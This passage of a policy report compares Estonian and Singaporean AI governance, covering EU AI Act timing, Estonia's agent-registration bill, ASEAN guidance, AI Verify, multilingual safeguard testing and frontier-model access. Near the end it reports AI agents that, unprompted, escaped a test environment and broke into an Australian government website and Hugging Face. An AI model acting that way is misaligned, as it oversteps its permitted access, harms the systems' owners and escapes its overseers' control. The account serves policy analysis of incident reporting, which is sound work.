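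The case for delay was strong where the standards didn't exist. The Tartu company can't show that its software meets an unwritten standard, and if it guesses, it may have to do the work twice. Opponents of the delay had a better argument about incentives. Companies that had started early gained little by doing so, and those that had waited learned that waiting can be an advantage. Singapore has the same problem when it hints at future rules without giving a date. A fixed deadline solves this only if companies believe the EU won't move it again.

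Pinsent Masons reports that Parliament and the governments agreed on fixed dates, and Parliament adopted the text on 16 June 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026). Estonia got what it asked for, but other governments and many companies had wanted the same, and there is no sign that Estonia's support was decisive. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons cautioned that companies would still depend on unfinished secondary measures from the Commission.

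### A code for AI agents

The AI Act leaves room for national laws on matters it doesn't cover, and Estonia has begun to use it for AI agents. Under its plan, people could register a code for an AI agent that acts for them, so that an online service could tell the agent apart from its owner. Euronews' *Estonia creates AI ‘ID codes’ to govern autonomous agents* (2026) reported the plan in June. *Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 12 November the cabinet approved a bill to amend the Public Information Act.

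Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) explains that a shared register would link each code to a person, so the authorities could check whom an agent was acting for. Liina Vahtras, the economy minister, gave the example of an agent that finds a cheap flight, chooses a seat and pays with its owner's credit card. The first version of the plan also covered companies and let each person register several agents. The government then excluded companies and limited each person to one agent, and it will assess how that works before going further.

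Experts warned that the register could create security risks and fail to achieve its goals. It could fail because fraudsters have no reason to register their agents, so a missing code proves little until most honest users have one. Someone with separate agents for email and banking could register only one of them. The scheme also leaves out companies, so it wouldn't help with the agent of a shop or a bank.

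Estonia has moved away from the task force's 2019 view that a central register would be premature. Agents have changed since then, but the code still attributes their actions to a human. Estonia is also ahead of Singapore, which has only promised to consider a registry, but the Estonian bill still needs parliament's approval.

### What membership is worth

Estonia makes up about 0.04% of the world economy. If the hypothetical developer from the first section, with sales of $20 billion a year, made that share of its sales in Estonia, it would sell $8 million worth there and make a profit of $2.4 million. Estonia alone couldn't impose even the $5 million documentation duty, because the developer would do better to leave. As part of the EU market, where the developer would make $1.2 billion a year in profit, Estonia can get both the documentation and the $40 million redesign. The Commission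 could fine the developer up to $600 million, or 250 years of its Estonian profits.

In exchange, Estonia gives up some control over the rules. Most EU laws need the support of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's people. Estonia is one of 27 member states and has only 0.3% of the population, so it can't block a law without several larger allies. It can still bring small proposals into the negotiations. In the February position, for example, the cabinet proposed that the EU host its new portal for reporting cyber incidents at an EU agency's headquarters in Estonia.

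Estonia gains less over a non-member than these numbers suggest, because some of what EU law requires, such as the watermarks in Claude's text, also reaches countries that never set up an authority or joined the negotiations. But Estonians also get protections that tend to apply only within the EU, such as documented risk assessments and, once the government appoints one, an authority that can take a faulty recruitment tool off the market.

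How much the AI Act adds to an Estonian company's costs depends on where it sells. If the Tartu company has customers in Germany, it would have to meet the Act's requirements even if Estonia were outside the EU. If it sells only to Estonian employers, it faces costs that the government's 2019 approach would probably have spared it. A firm with €500,000 in yearly sales that spent €50,000 on compliance would spend a tenth of its revenue, while a competitor selling across the EU could spread the same cost over many more customers.

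## The ASEAN guide and Singapore's influence abroad

Estonia has a say in its neighbours' AI rules because it votes in the EU. Singapore's regional bloc, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), can't pass laws that bind its members, so Singapore has to write guidance that others choose to copy. It has wanted them to do so since at least January 2020, when a government announcement, reposted as CUJO AI's *Singapore and World Economic Forum Driving AI Adoption and Innovation* (2020), expressed the hope that Singapore's approach would become a "common global reference point". Southeast Asian governments have since copied much of it, but there is much less evidence of copying elsewhere.

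### How to tell who copied whom

Similar AI principles in two countries are weak evidence that one influenced the other, because both may have drawn on the same source, such as the OECD. Allen and colleagues cite a 2023 count of more than 200 AI ethics guidelines and policies worldwide, and most such documents recommend fairness and transparency.

It is hard to tell whether Singapore led or followed international work on AI principles. The PDPC released its framework in January 2019, four months before the OECD adopted its principles, but wrote that it had used existing ethical principles. It also said the 2020 edition drew partly on feedback from OECD and European Commission expert groups in which Singapore took part. Singapore may have both influenced those groups and learned from them, but the published texts don't show how much it did of each.

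Unusual details that appear in two policy documents, such as an odd example, are better evidence of copying than shared principles. Scholars who study old manuscripts look for shared mistakes for the same reason, since two scribes are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently. Dates can then show which document came first, and it also helps to know whether the same officials or consultants worked on both. Officials' statements are useful when they name a particular source, but general praise means little because diplomats often praise each other's frameworks.

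### The 2024 guide, part by part

ASEAN, which then had ten members, announced its guide at a meeting of digital ministers in February 2024. Like Singapore's 2020 framework, it is voluntary, is written mainly for organisations that use AI, and covers AI that makes or supports decisions.

| Part | Singapore, 2020 | ASEAN, 2024 | Evidence of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Two | Seven | Weak |
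| Who is responsible inside the firm | Section on internal governance | Same title and almost the same description | Strong |
| Human involvement | Three levels, chosen by how likely and how severe the harm is | The same levels and grid, plus three risk categories | Strong |
| Data and models | Section on operations management | Same title and description, but arranged by stages in an AI system's life | Fairly strong |
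| Communication with customers and staff | Section on stakeholder interaction | Same title and description | Strong |
| Advice to governments | None | Five national and three regional recommendations | None |

The best evidence of Singapore's influence is in the section on human involvement. In a footnote, the PDPC gives two cases where a person can't sensibly approve each decision, high-speed financial trading and driverless vehicles. ASEAN (2024) uses the same two examples in nearly the same words. Both documents also warn that if enough people follow the same stock-picking algorithm, they may all buy and sell at once and make the market less stable. The OECD's principles are short and contain none of these examples.

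The ASEAN guide changes some of what it takes from Singapore's framework. To explain how a person can supervise a system without approving every step, the PDPC describes a driver changing a satnav's route, while ASEAN describes a driver with hands on the wheel of a car that mostly drives itself. ASEAN also added a warning about people who approve whatever the system suggests because it is usually right.

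The seven principles probably draw more on European work. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group published seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including "privacy and data governance". The ASEAN guide has a principle with the same name, and it lists the European document among the texts consulted, along with one from UNESCO. So the guide seems to combine principles from several places with practical advice mostly from Singapore.

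Singapore's role is clear in other ways too. Three of the guide's six case studies are Singaporean: a health technology start-up, the education ministry and the government's Smart Nation Group. The guide recommends AI Verify to businesses across the region. The National Law Review notes that the guide's risk assessment template is adapted from one by Singapore's privacy regulator. Josephine Teo, then Singapore's communications minister, chaired the meeting where the guide was announced, according to BowerGroupAsia's *ASEAN Announces Much-Anticipated Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. Allen and colleagues also see Singapore's influence in the guide, and this evidence supports their view.

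### The extension to generative AI

The copying is even clearer in the generative AI extension that ASEAN (2025) published in January 2025. Singapore had finished its own generative AI framework eight months earlier, covering nine subjects from accountability to AI for the public good. ASEAN's extension covers the same nine, with the same names and in the same order. Organisations working separately might each choose accountability or security, but they wouldn't all produce the same full list.

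ASEAN wrote the extension for its own policymakers, so it proposes projects, while Singapore advises firms and developers. The extension suggests pooling text in the region's languages for local developers to train models on, and agreeing on what model developers should disclose to the businesses that use their models. For accountability, it recommends an arrangement like that in cloud computing contracts, which spell out what the provider and the customer are each responsible for.

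The broad list of references includes the EU AI Act, Chinese and American frameworks, and papers by Google, Meta and Microsoft. ASEAN also consulted experts from the consultancy Accenture, used the firm's internal AI programme as one of four case studies, and took from an Accenture report the estimate that generative AI could be worth nearly S$6 trillion to the Asia-Pacific region by 2038. Accenture sells AI services, so ASEAN should have found another source for at least the estimate.

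### Lobbying by firms and the EU

In October 2023, Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* reported that a confidential draft of the 2024 guide had gone to technology companies, including Meta, IBM and Google, for comment. According to DW's *AI regulations*, the EU had sent officials to a dozen Asian countries that summer, including Singapore and the Philippines, to persuade governments to support its stricter approach. Reuters called the draft a setback for the EU.

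The companies got a guide they could accept, with no list of banned uses and no penalties. The ASEAN Magazine covered it under the title *A Business-friendly ASEAN Guide for AI Ethics and Governance*. But the companies' comments probably don't explain why the guide is voluntary, because ASEAN's 2021 digital plan had already called for "best practice guidance" on AI governance and ethics. (Trajano (2025) writes in *Charting ASEAN’s Path to AI Governance* that the plan never mentions AI, but the guide cites item 2.7 of the plan.) ASEAN also had no practical way to make the guide binding.

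Companies may still have softened particular passages. Comparing the draft they received with the final guide would show whether they did, but ASEAN hasn't published the draft.

An article on a London School of Economics blog (LSE, 2024) argues that ASEAN picked no side among the great powers and put its own development first. The guide's sources fit that view, since they include both European and American texts. But on whether to have binding rules, the question that most divided the EU from the companies, ASEAN was much closer to the companies.

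### What members did next

Trajano, a researcher at a Singapore university, surveyed the region in September 2025 and found that no ASEAN member had yet passed a dedicated AI law.

| Country | Position in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Brunei | Its own voluntary guide, with the same title as ASEAN's |
| Malaysia | Voluntary national guidelines and a national AI office |
| Thailand | A draft decree modelled partly on the EU AI Act, and a separate draft law to promote AI |
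| Indonesia | A draft presidential regulation, with existing law covering some harms |
| Philippines | Narrow binding rules, such as disclosure of AI use in elections |
| Vietnam | Rules in labour and cybersecurity law |
| Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar | No national AI strategy, and close attention to the ASEAN guide |

Three months later, on 10 December 2025, Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence, which took effect on 1 March 2026. It sorts AI systems into low, medium and high risk. Suppose a company sells a hospital in Hanoi software that looks for tumours in scans. The company has to classify the software itself and notify the science ministry if the risk is medium or high. If the risk is high, the software needs an assessment against the law's requirements before the hospital can use it. A foreign supplier of a high-risk system needs a contact in Vietnam.

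The Vietnamese law also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to label AI-generated images, audio and video. Systems already in use got extra time to comply, until September 2027 in health, education and finance, and until March 2027 elsewhere. Under the ASEAN guide, the same hospital would only get advice, such as to test the software first and let a doctor make the final diagnosis.

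Thailand's draft decree would be similar. It would require companies to register high-risk systems, such as face recognition for surveillance, with the government. It would also ban some uses and penalize companies that break the rules. Indonesia relies more on a law that treats an AI system as an "electronic agent" and makes its operator liable for harm unless the operator can prove that the user was negligent. The draft regulation would add to this law, and Trajano expected further rules for health and education. Malaysia was further from binding rules in September 2025, but its digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, later said that the government was drafting a bill.

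### Whether the guide helped or delayed these laws

Supporters can argue that the guide gave governments that had never discussed AI rules common terms for risk and human oversight. ISEAS (2024), a research institute in Singapore, credits the guide with laying the groundwork for regional discussion. Critics can argue that governments under pressure to legislate could use the guide as an excuse not to.

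The dates don't support either argument very well. Thailand started drafting its decree in 2022, before the guide existed, and was still reviewing it in 2025. Vietnam passed its law only 22 months after the guide came out, so the guide can't have held it up for long.

Vietnam's law doesn't seem to draw much on the guide either. It sorts AI by risk, as both the guide and the EU's law do. But it also makes assessment compulsory for high-risk systems, as the EU's law does, while the guide only advises firms to assess a system's risks, and to test or certify it, before they use it. Vietnam probably learned more from Brussels, and perhaps from other Asian laws, than from ASEAN.

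The ASEAN guide made more difference to countries with less capacity to write their own guidance. Brunei followed its approach closely, and Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar could refer to a finished text. The guide seems to have had little influence on whether the larger members would legislate.

One reason may be that Singapore has no general AI law for other countries to copy. A ministry that wants advice for companies can adapt the PDPC's framework in a few months, but one that needs definitions, inspectors' powers and penalties has to look elsewhere, and EU law has all three. Trajano thinks Singapore is missing an opportunity to lead the region towards binding rules, and points to Singapore's Cybersecurity Act as proof that it can write and enforce them. To lead in this way, Singapore would have to accept the burdens of a law at home for the sake of influence abroad, which is a lot to ask of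 a government that isn't convinced it needs the law.

Singapore's advice may also work less well in countries that copy it. Allen and colleagues caution that other countries would have to allow for different social and institutional conditions. Singaporean firms know that their government can pass a law in weeks and that some of its regulators inspect what they advise on. Firms in Laos have much less reason to expect laws or inspections to follow the same advice.

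ISEAS warns that the guide's checks would burden small businesses most, and that people with the right skills, such as cybersecurity, are scarce. ASEAN partly acknowledges this by telling smaller companies that an AI ethics board may be too much for them and that they can focus on the main risks instead.

### Matching AI Verify to foreign standards

Larger economies are unlikely to copy Singapore's frameworks, so Singapore has instead tried to make its tools compatible with theirs. In October 2023, IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a "crosswalk", a table that matches items in AI Verify with items on the same subject in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The AI Verify Foundation has also matched AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI.

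Suppose a Singaporean software firm has finished the AI Verify checklist, and an American customer then asks how it handles 70 items in the NIST framework. If the crosswalk between the two matches 50 of those items, the firm can reuse its existing documents for them and write new answers for the other 20. At three hours an item, that saves 150 of 210 hours. A small firm might otherwise have turned the customer down.

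But a match only means that two items cover the same subject. Under AI Verify, a written policy on communicating with consumers is enough to answer yes, while the American customer may want proof that staff follow it. Matching doesn't replace certification either, so a firm that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still has to pay an auditor.

*Singapore's Digital & AI Governance*, by the law firm authors Yee and Kim, argues that matching Singapore's frameworks to others makes compliance easier for multinational companies, and that following Singapore's frameworks will probably help them comply elsewhere. This is reasonable for voluntary standards like NIST's, but less convincing for binding law such as the AI Act, which applies whatever a company's AI Verify report contains.

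A crosswalk is also weak evidence of influence because it doesn't change either text. NIST published its framework in January 2023, eight months after Singapore released AI Verify, and the crosswalk came later. NIST's participation does show that it took AI Verify seriously, which most small countries couldn't expect for their toolkits.

No larger government outside Southeast Asia appears to have credited Singapore with a change in its own rules or guidance. Such influence would most plausibly come through committees. Allen and colleagues describe Singapore's work in the international group that writes ISO's AI standards, and Singaporean officials also took part in the OECD and EU expert groups. If one of them improved a clause, a much larger country may now be using it, but outsiders can rarely check because these bodies publish agreed texts without recording who proposed what.

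According to Yeong Zee Kin, chief executive of the Singapore Academy of Law, Southeast Asian governments can use other countries' AI rules as templates because countries have "a fairly consistent set of principles" for responsible AI (quoted in Gordon, 2024). That helps Singapore's frameworks spread, but it also means that a government can fairly easily replace them with someone else's.

### The playbook for small states

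In 2024, Singapore and Rwanda also published the *AI Playbook for Small States*, which Yee and Kim describe as practical guidance for governments with limited capacity to regulate. In September 2025, Singapore added the playbook to the Singapore Digital Gateway, a website that offers officials in other countries more than 30 of Singapore's AI and digital government resources.

Rwanda was a sensible partner because it is also a small economy but much poorer than Singapore, so its officials could point out advice that only a rich country could follow. The Rwandan cabinet had already approved a national AI policy in 2023, the year before the playbook, so Rwanda's involvement doesn't show that the playbook changed its policy.

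There is no well-documented case of a country basing a law, strategy or regulator's guidance on the playbook. The best evidence would be a national policy that cited it or reused its structure, as ASEAN did with the model frameworks. A government could have used the playbook privately, for example to train officials, but Singapore would have good reason to publicise that.

African governments already had other texts to draw on. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) counts 13 African countries, including Rwanda, that had introduced AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025. The African Union released a continental strategy in July 2024. Okolo and Raji note that it shares some language with the EU AI Act but sorts risks differently, with categories for environmental harm and for threats to African values. The strategy raises concerns about mining pollution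 and the water that data centres use, which are much less pressing in Singapore.

Okolo and Raji also report criticism that European rules spread to countries with different norms, economies and enforcement capacity. A playbook written by two small states should avoid some of these problems, and voluntary advice is easier to adapt than a statute. But Singapore's income per person is many times Rwanda's, and countries would still need people to carry out the advice.

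### Singapore as a connector

Tran's idea of "selective alignment" is that Singapore could be useful to other governments, even if they never copied its rules, by concentrating on procedures that fit with everyone's rules. The paper contrasts this with the strategies of two other countries positioned between the United States and China. South Korea delays commitments because its chip makers depend on both powers. India tries to change what governments discuss, for example by moving the G20's debate about AI towards economic development.

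Singapore's Project Moonshot, a toolkit for testing chatbots, includes tests from MLCommons, an engineering consortium based in the United States, and from the Beijing Academy of AI. A company can use both American and Chinese tests through one program. BowerGroupAsia reports that the ASEAN meeting Teo chaired in 2024 also produced a memorandum with China on digital cooperation and an updated joint guide to ASEAN's and the EU's model contracts for transferring data. The guide helps a company see where the two contracts agree, as a crosswalk does for AI standards.

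Tran goes further, arguing that Singapore's certificates and audit rules gain authority across Southeast Asia because much of the region's data passes through Singapore's undersea cables and data centres. This is the weakest part of the argument. If an Indonesian bank keeps its data in a Singaporean data centre, the data centre has to obey Singaporean law, but the bank doesn't have to test its loan model with AI Verify, and neither does a bank in Singapore. The cables may make Singapore a convenient place to do business without giving its AI guidance any authority.

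Tran doesn't assume that Singapore planned its role, or that a central position in a network leads directly to influence. The paper compares only three countries, so it can't show what would have happened without Singapore's frameworks. Singapore was already a financial centre and a trusted host for negotiations, so other governments might have come to it for AI discussions anyway.

The connector argument also depends on rival powers continuing to disagree. If the United States, China and the EU accepted each other's tests, companies would have less need for a neutral country to match them up. Singapore would also lose out if governments accepted only their own countries' tests, because they would have no use for a Singaporean certificate.

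If foreign regulators accepted test reports from firms accredited in Singapore, that would show its guidance has gained this kind of standing. The AI Verify Foundation accredited its first five testing firms in October 2026. Indonesia's financial regulator, for example, might accept a report from one of them without asking the bank to repeat the test in Indonesia, which would make the accreditation worth money to the bank and the tester. No foreign regulator appears to have accepted such a report yet, though the scheme is only two months old.

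## Singapore and the risks of frontier models

A testing firm accredited in Singapore can check a local bank's chatbot, but foreign companies build the most capable models, and some of these are never sold in Singapore. The government can't license the developers and has no binding rules for them. It can still test the models it can get, bring researchers and companies together, ask developers for access and warnings, and protect its own systems, and in 2026 it had to rely on all four.

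### An institute without powers

Singapore has a public AI safety institute that tests advanced models and researches their risks. It is mostly an added role for an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which the government gave the role in 2024. According to the institute, the centre shares the technical work with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which also handles policy and relations with foreign governments.

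A S$50 million grant that began in October 2022, before the institute existed, funds the Centre. The grant also pays for research on data sharing and the training of 100 researchers. The institute lists no budget or headcount of its own. If the whole grant went on salaries of S$200,000 a year for five years, it would employ 50 people and leave nothing for computing.

The institute tests models, studies effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots, and works with its counterparts abroad. None of this lets it require a developer to hand over a model, answer questions or delay a release. There is no public record of a developer giving it a model before release.

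The institute's host, the Digital Trust Centre, also leans towards everyday harms in its research. The projects it lists deal with prejudice, invented facts, toxic content and the like, and none is about biological weapons or systems that escape human control. Josephine Teo gave a reason for such priorities at a panel in February 2026. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Teo (2026) said that Southeast Asian governments should start with "near and present dangers", such as fake images of women and children, or the conversation may feel too theoretical and lose their attention. That is sensible advice for building a regional coalition, but it also means that the institute's closest partners are unlikely to push it towards the rarer and worse risks.

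### Testing models in ten languages

The institute runs its most substantial tests with other countries. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore announces new AI safety initiatives* describes Singapore as co-leader of testing in the international network of AI safety institutes. The network has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

One exercise examined whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore led it, with Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 27B, both open-weight models that anyone can download. The ten languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

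Singapore tested both models with its Moonshot toolkit, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into dropping its safeguards. A language model marked the answers, and people checked its marks.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm. The automatic marker also varied in reliability, so the participants still needed human reviewers. The participants concluded that translators should adapt prompts to the local culture and that reviewers need clearer instructions.

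The exercise could detect only large gaps between languages. If the 6,000 prompts were spread evenly over nine languages and five harms, each combination of language and harm would have about 130. If a model refused 90% of those, the margin of error on its refusal rate would be about five percentage points either way.

Still, it is useful for Singapore to be good at testing models in languages other than English. A safeguard is weak if a user can avoid it by switching from English to Malay, and a developer in San Francisco may have few people who can read the Malay answers. The same weakness would matter far more in a model that could help with a cyber attack.

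Singapore's partners didn't all have equal roles in the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines African evaluation projects, classes Kenya's role as "extractive collaboration". Kenyan staff annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili analysis, but they didn't choose the models, define the measures or repeat the tests. Singapore built the tools and led the analysis. With frontier developers, Singapore is often in much the same position as Kenya was, contributing to a process in which someone else decides what it may examine.

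A later exercise on AI agents covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, with Singapore leading on the first two and the UK on the third. Participants translated English test sets into eight other languages and had native speakers check the translations, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). Singapore ran the tests for the areas it led, and France and South Korea also tried their own variations. This time participants used two language models as graders, so that they could compare the models' grades with each other and with the human reviewers'.

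The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, so they paid more attention to flaws in the method than to the models' scores. That is a reasonable aim for a young field, but it leads to better tests rather than conclusions about any model. Singapore has also run smaller studies with Japan, Canada and South Korea on translated safety tests, the consistency of automated grading, and data leaks by agents doing routine tasks.

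The institutes in the multilingual exercise could download both models, which dated from 2024, so they could test them without asking anyone's permission. By 2026, only the developers and a few chosen partners could run the models that worried governments most.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has had more success as a host. In April 2025 it brought together researchers, officials and company staff to agree on what AI safety research should tackle first, and the meeting produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, written by IMDA officials for the OECD, reports that more than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed. The Consensus has no signatories because it is a research agenda and creates no obligations.

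The Consensus sorts technical research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It takes a defence-in-depth approach, in which each layer should catch what the previous one missed. For example, if a model might help someone attack a hospital's computers, research on risk assessment would measure how much it helps, research on development would look for ways to make it refuse, and research on control would look for ways to detect and stop the misuse.

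Few governments could have brought American AI companies and Chinese researchers to the same meeting that spring. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had sent people, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing called the result a promising sign in a time of geopolitical division (Euronews, 2025).

There is little evidence that the Consensus changed anyone's spending. Governments at a later roundtable in Singapore acknowledged it as an important document for future discussions, according to MDDI's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable*, but acknowledging it did not require them to fund anything. In January 2026 Singapore announced more than S$1 billion for public AI research up to 2030. The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026) lists responsible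 AI, more efficient systems and training among the priorities. But Singapore was already paying for responsible AI research in 2022, so it might well have done the same without the Consensus.

No laboratory or foreign funder appears to have credited the Consensus with prompting a project. Even a clear match between its priorities and a laboratory's work would be weak evidence of its influence, because the drafters drew on the International AI Safety Report and other existing lists. A call for grant applications that cited particular sections of the Consensus would be better evidence.

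The second meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, and its report followed in July. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. People from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office also took part. All of them contributed as individuals, so their employers didn't endorse the text.

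The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing for the failures and misuse that the other three do not stop. For the hospital, that might mean repairing its software faster. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. Several of them, such as limiting an agent's access, are already in IMDA's agentic framework.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that investment in AI capabilities still outpaces safety work. It adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms". This conclusion is awkward for Singapore, whose government organised the meeting but relies on voluntary guidance. More research won't help if developers already know how to prevent an incident and don't, and Singapore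 has chosen not to provide the accountability itself.

### Parliament asks about Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in all the major operating systems and web browsers. Because the same ability could help attackers, Anthropic didn't release the model publicly and instead gave access to a limited group of firms so that they could fix their software first.

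The MP Louis Chua asked whether the Singapore government or any local bank had access to Mythos, and whether the government could assess the model's risks (Workers' Party, *Written Answers to WP's Oral Questions and Written Questions*, 2026). Other MPs asked about the danger to banks and essential services.

The ministry answered on 5 May. According to MDDI (2026), the government did not have access to Mythos and knew of no local bank that did. It did "not assume that we will always have early access to every frontier model". Because it could not test Mythos, it was judging the risk from published evaluations, threat intelligence and its contacts with the major laboratories. It was also working with partners who had access.

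CSA, the cybersecurity agency, led this assessment. The reply didn't mention the AI Safety Institute, although most people would expect such an institute to assess a dangerous new model.

The ministry also argued that access to Mythos mattered less than it seemed, because the model was part of a continuum. It said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already had comparable cyber abilities and was more widely available, and that openly downloadable models would probably catch up within months. This is a decent argument, and if it is right, Singapore could learn much of what it needed by testing GPT-5.5.

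But besides an assessment, access to Mythos would have given Singapore a way to find and repair flaws in its own software, as the firms with access were doing. When one of those firms fixed a web browser, everyone in Singapore who used the browser benefited. Nobody was using Mythos to check software that only a Singaporean bank or power company runs, though, so the owners of that software would have to find its flaws with weaker tools before attackers got stronger ones.

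Singapore could do nothing about the model, but the government used the powers it had to put pressure on organisations that such a model might be used against. That same day, CSA wrote to the boards and senior leaders of all critical infrastructure owners, setting out its expectations, including a review of their cyber risks. It was also reviewing the owners' legal obligations to account for faster attacks. MAS had already called in the heads of major financial institutions.

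### What the developers have agreed to

Since then Singapore has tried to build closer ties with the developers, signing memorandums of understanding with three of the most important ones. Such memorandums set out intentions and rarely create legal duties.

| Company | What the agreement covers | Access to models before release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A laboratory for applied AI, training, and wider use of AI, with more than S$300 million from OpenAI | Not a stated aim |
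| Microsoft, June 2026 | Testing methods, sharing information, and a policy framework for trusted access to frontier models | To be worked out |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Technical exchanges on evaluating models, building skills, and responsible adoption | No priority access |

The OpenAI agreement, as MDDI presented it, is mainly about industry. The Microsoft agreement comes closest to addressing the problem that Mythos exposed. TechNode Global lists the framework for trusted access as one of the agreement's three areas, and IMDA argued at the time that earlier access would let trusted partners strengthen their defences. But IMDA acknowledged in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) that Microsoft is not a leading frontier developer like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through its cloud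 service, but it doesn't decide who gets access first.

*Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that Anthropic signed an agreement with a Singapore ministry on 14 October, at the opening of its Singapore office. Its co-founder Ben Mann said that when the company trains a new model, "nobody really knows what exactly the capabilities are", and that working with safety institutes helps to find out. On the same day, Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, said that Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models. Organisations there can apply to the company's verification programme for cyber work, as organisations anywhere can.

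Singapore has close ties to Anthropic. GIC, its sovereign wealth fund, led a US$30 billion investment round in the company in February 2026. More than 1,500 officers of the government's technology agency use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Singapore ranks second among 121 countries in use of Claude relative to population. Yet investment, custom and goodwill do not appear to have been enough to get Singapore early access.

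Singapore's much longer record in testing doesn't seem to have put it ahead of Japan or Australia in reaching an agreement with Anthropic either. Japan's AI Safety Institute signed one in October 2025, covering exchanges on how to evaluate models (Japan AISI, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。*, 2025). Australia followed in March 2026 with an agreement that Anthropic (2026) describes as centred on work with Australia's AI Safety Institute.

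### The breach in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent ran on a prototype model, and nobody had told it to attack the site. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian authorities weeks later, according to AsiaOne. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach publicly on 23 September.

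It was one of several such incidents. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Meta and Anthropic disclosed their own incidents in August and September, and Google also reported one.

Singapore's first parliamentary answer on the subject was weak. After reports that OpenAI models had carried out attacks on their own, the MP Lee Hui Ying asked how the government was assessing the risk. On 5 August, MDDI (2026) referred her to its May reply, which said that nobody had yet seen fully autonomous agents run whole attack campaigns, though it was only a matter of time. That statement needed at least an update after the July reports.

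By the time parliament met in October, Australia's experience was public. Teo told MPs that no Singapore government agency had received a report of an attack by an unsupervised agent. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Australia could have said the same for most of the summer. The only people in a position to report the attack there at first didn't notice it, and then didn't pass it on.

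The next day, 7 October, the MP Alex Yam asked Tan Kiat How whether AI developers have to notify the local authorities promptly of incidents. Tan said that Singapore "certainly welcomes" frontier companies taking responsibility and fixing problems as soon as possible. But he pointed out that malicious users can adapt publicly available models, so Singapore couldn't just wait for others to report that they were hacking it. He said organisations, especially those running critical infrastructure, had to protect themselves. He also said the government would keep reviewing the existing rules on reporting incidents.

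Tan's answer implied that developers have no such duty. The Cybersecurity Act requires the victim, the owner of the critical system, to report within two hours, but in the Australian case the victim was the last to find out.

Six days later K. Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, went further, saying that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies for full and immediate transparency. Chee (2026), in *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack*, quotes him asking for information "in real time". Shanmugam had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and had attended a roundtable with officials from Australia, China, Estonia, the United States and elsewhere. Asked whether the companies had agreed, he said they had shown a cooperative attitude but that it was "a work in progress". He also said everyone depends on these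 companies because they have the technology and the resources.

Australia, by contrast, announced in November that it would adopt mandatory AI safeguards, according to CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026).

### Would a duty to notify have helped?

A duty to notify would have helped Australia only in part. Suppose the breach happened on 15 June, OpenAI found it on 15 August and Australia heard on 15 September. (The months are roughly right but the days are invented.) A rule that gave developers 24 hours to report a breach they had found would have brought the news forward by about a month. It would not have helped in the first two months, when only better monitoring by OpenAI or the Australian government could have caught the breach. Tan's point about not waiting for others is right about those two months.

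He is also right that criminals using public models won't report themselves, but that isn't a reason to excuse the companies that would report. Drivers have to report accidents even though thieves in stolen cars won't.

A small state could also realistically impose a notification rule, since complying would cost a developer almost nothing in a normal year. Anthropic now has an office in Singapore and OpenAI is opening a laboratory there, so both would have staff under Singapore's jurisdiction. CSA already receives incident reports from infrastructure owners and could receive developers' notifications too.

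The stronger objections to a reporting duty are practical. Singapore would rarely find out that a developer had failed to report a breach, so the threat of a fine would be weak. A duty that starts when a developer discovers a breach might also make some developers less willing to look for one, unless the law required them to monitor their agents. Singapore couldn't enforce that requirement because it can't inspect laboratories in California.

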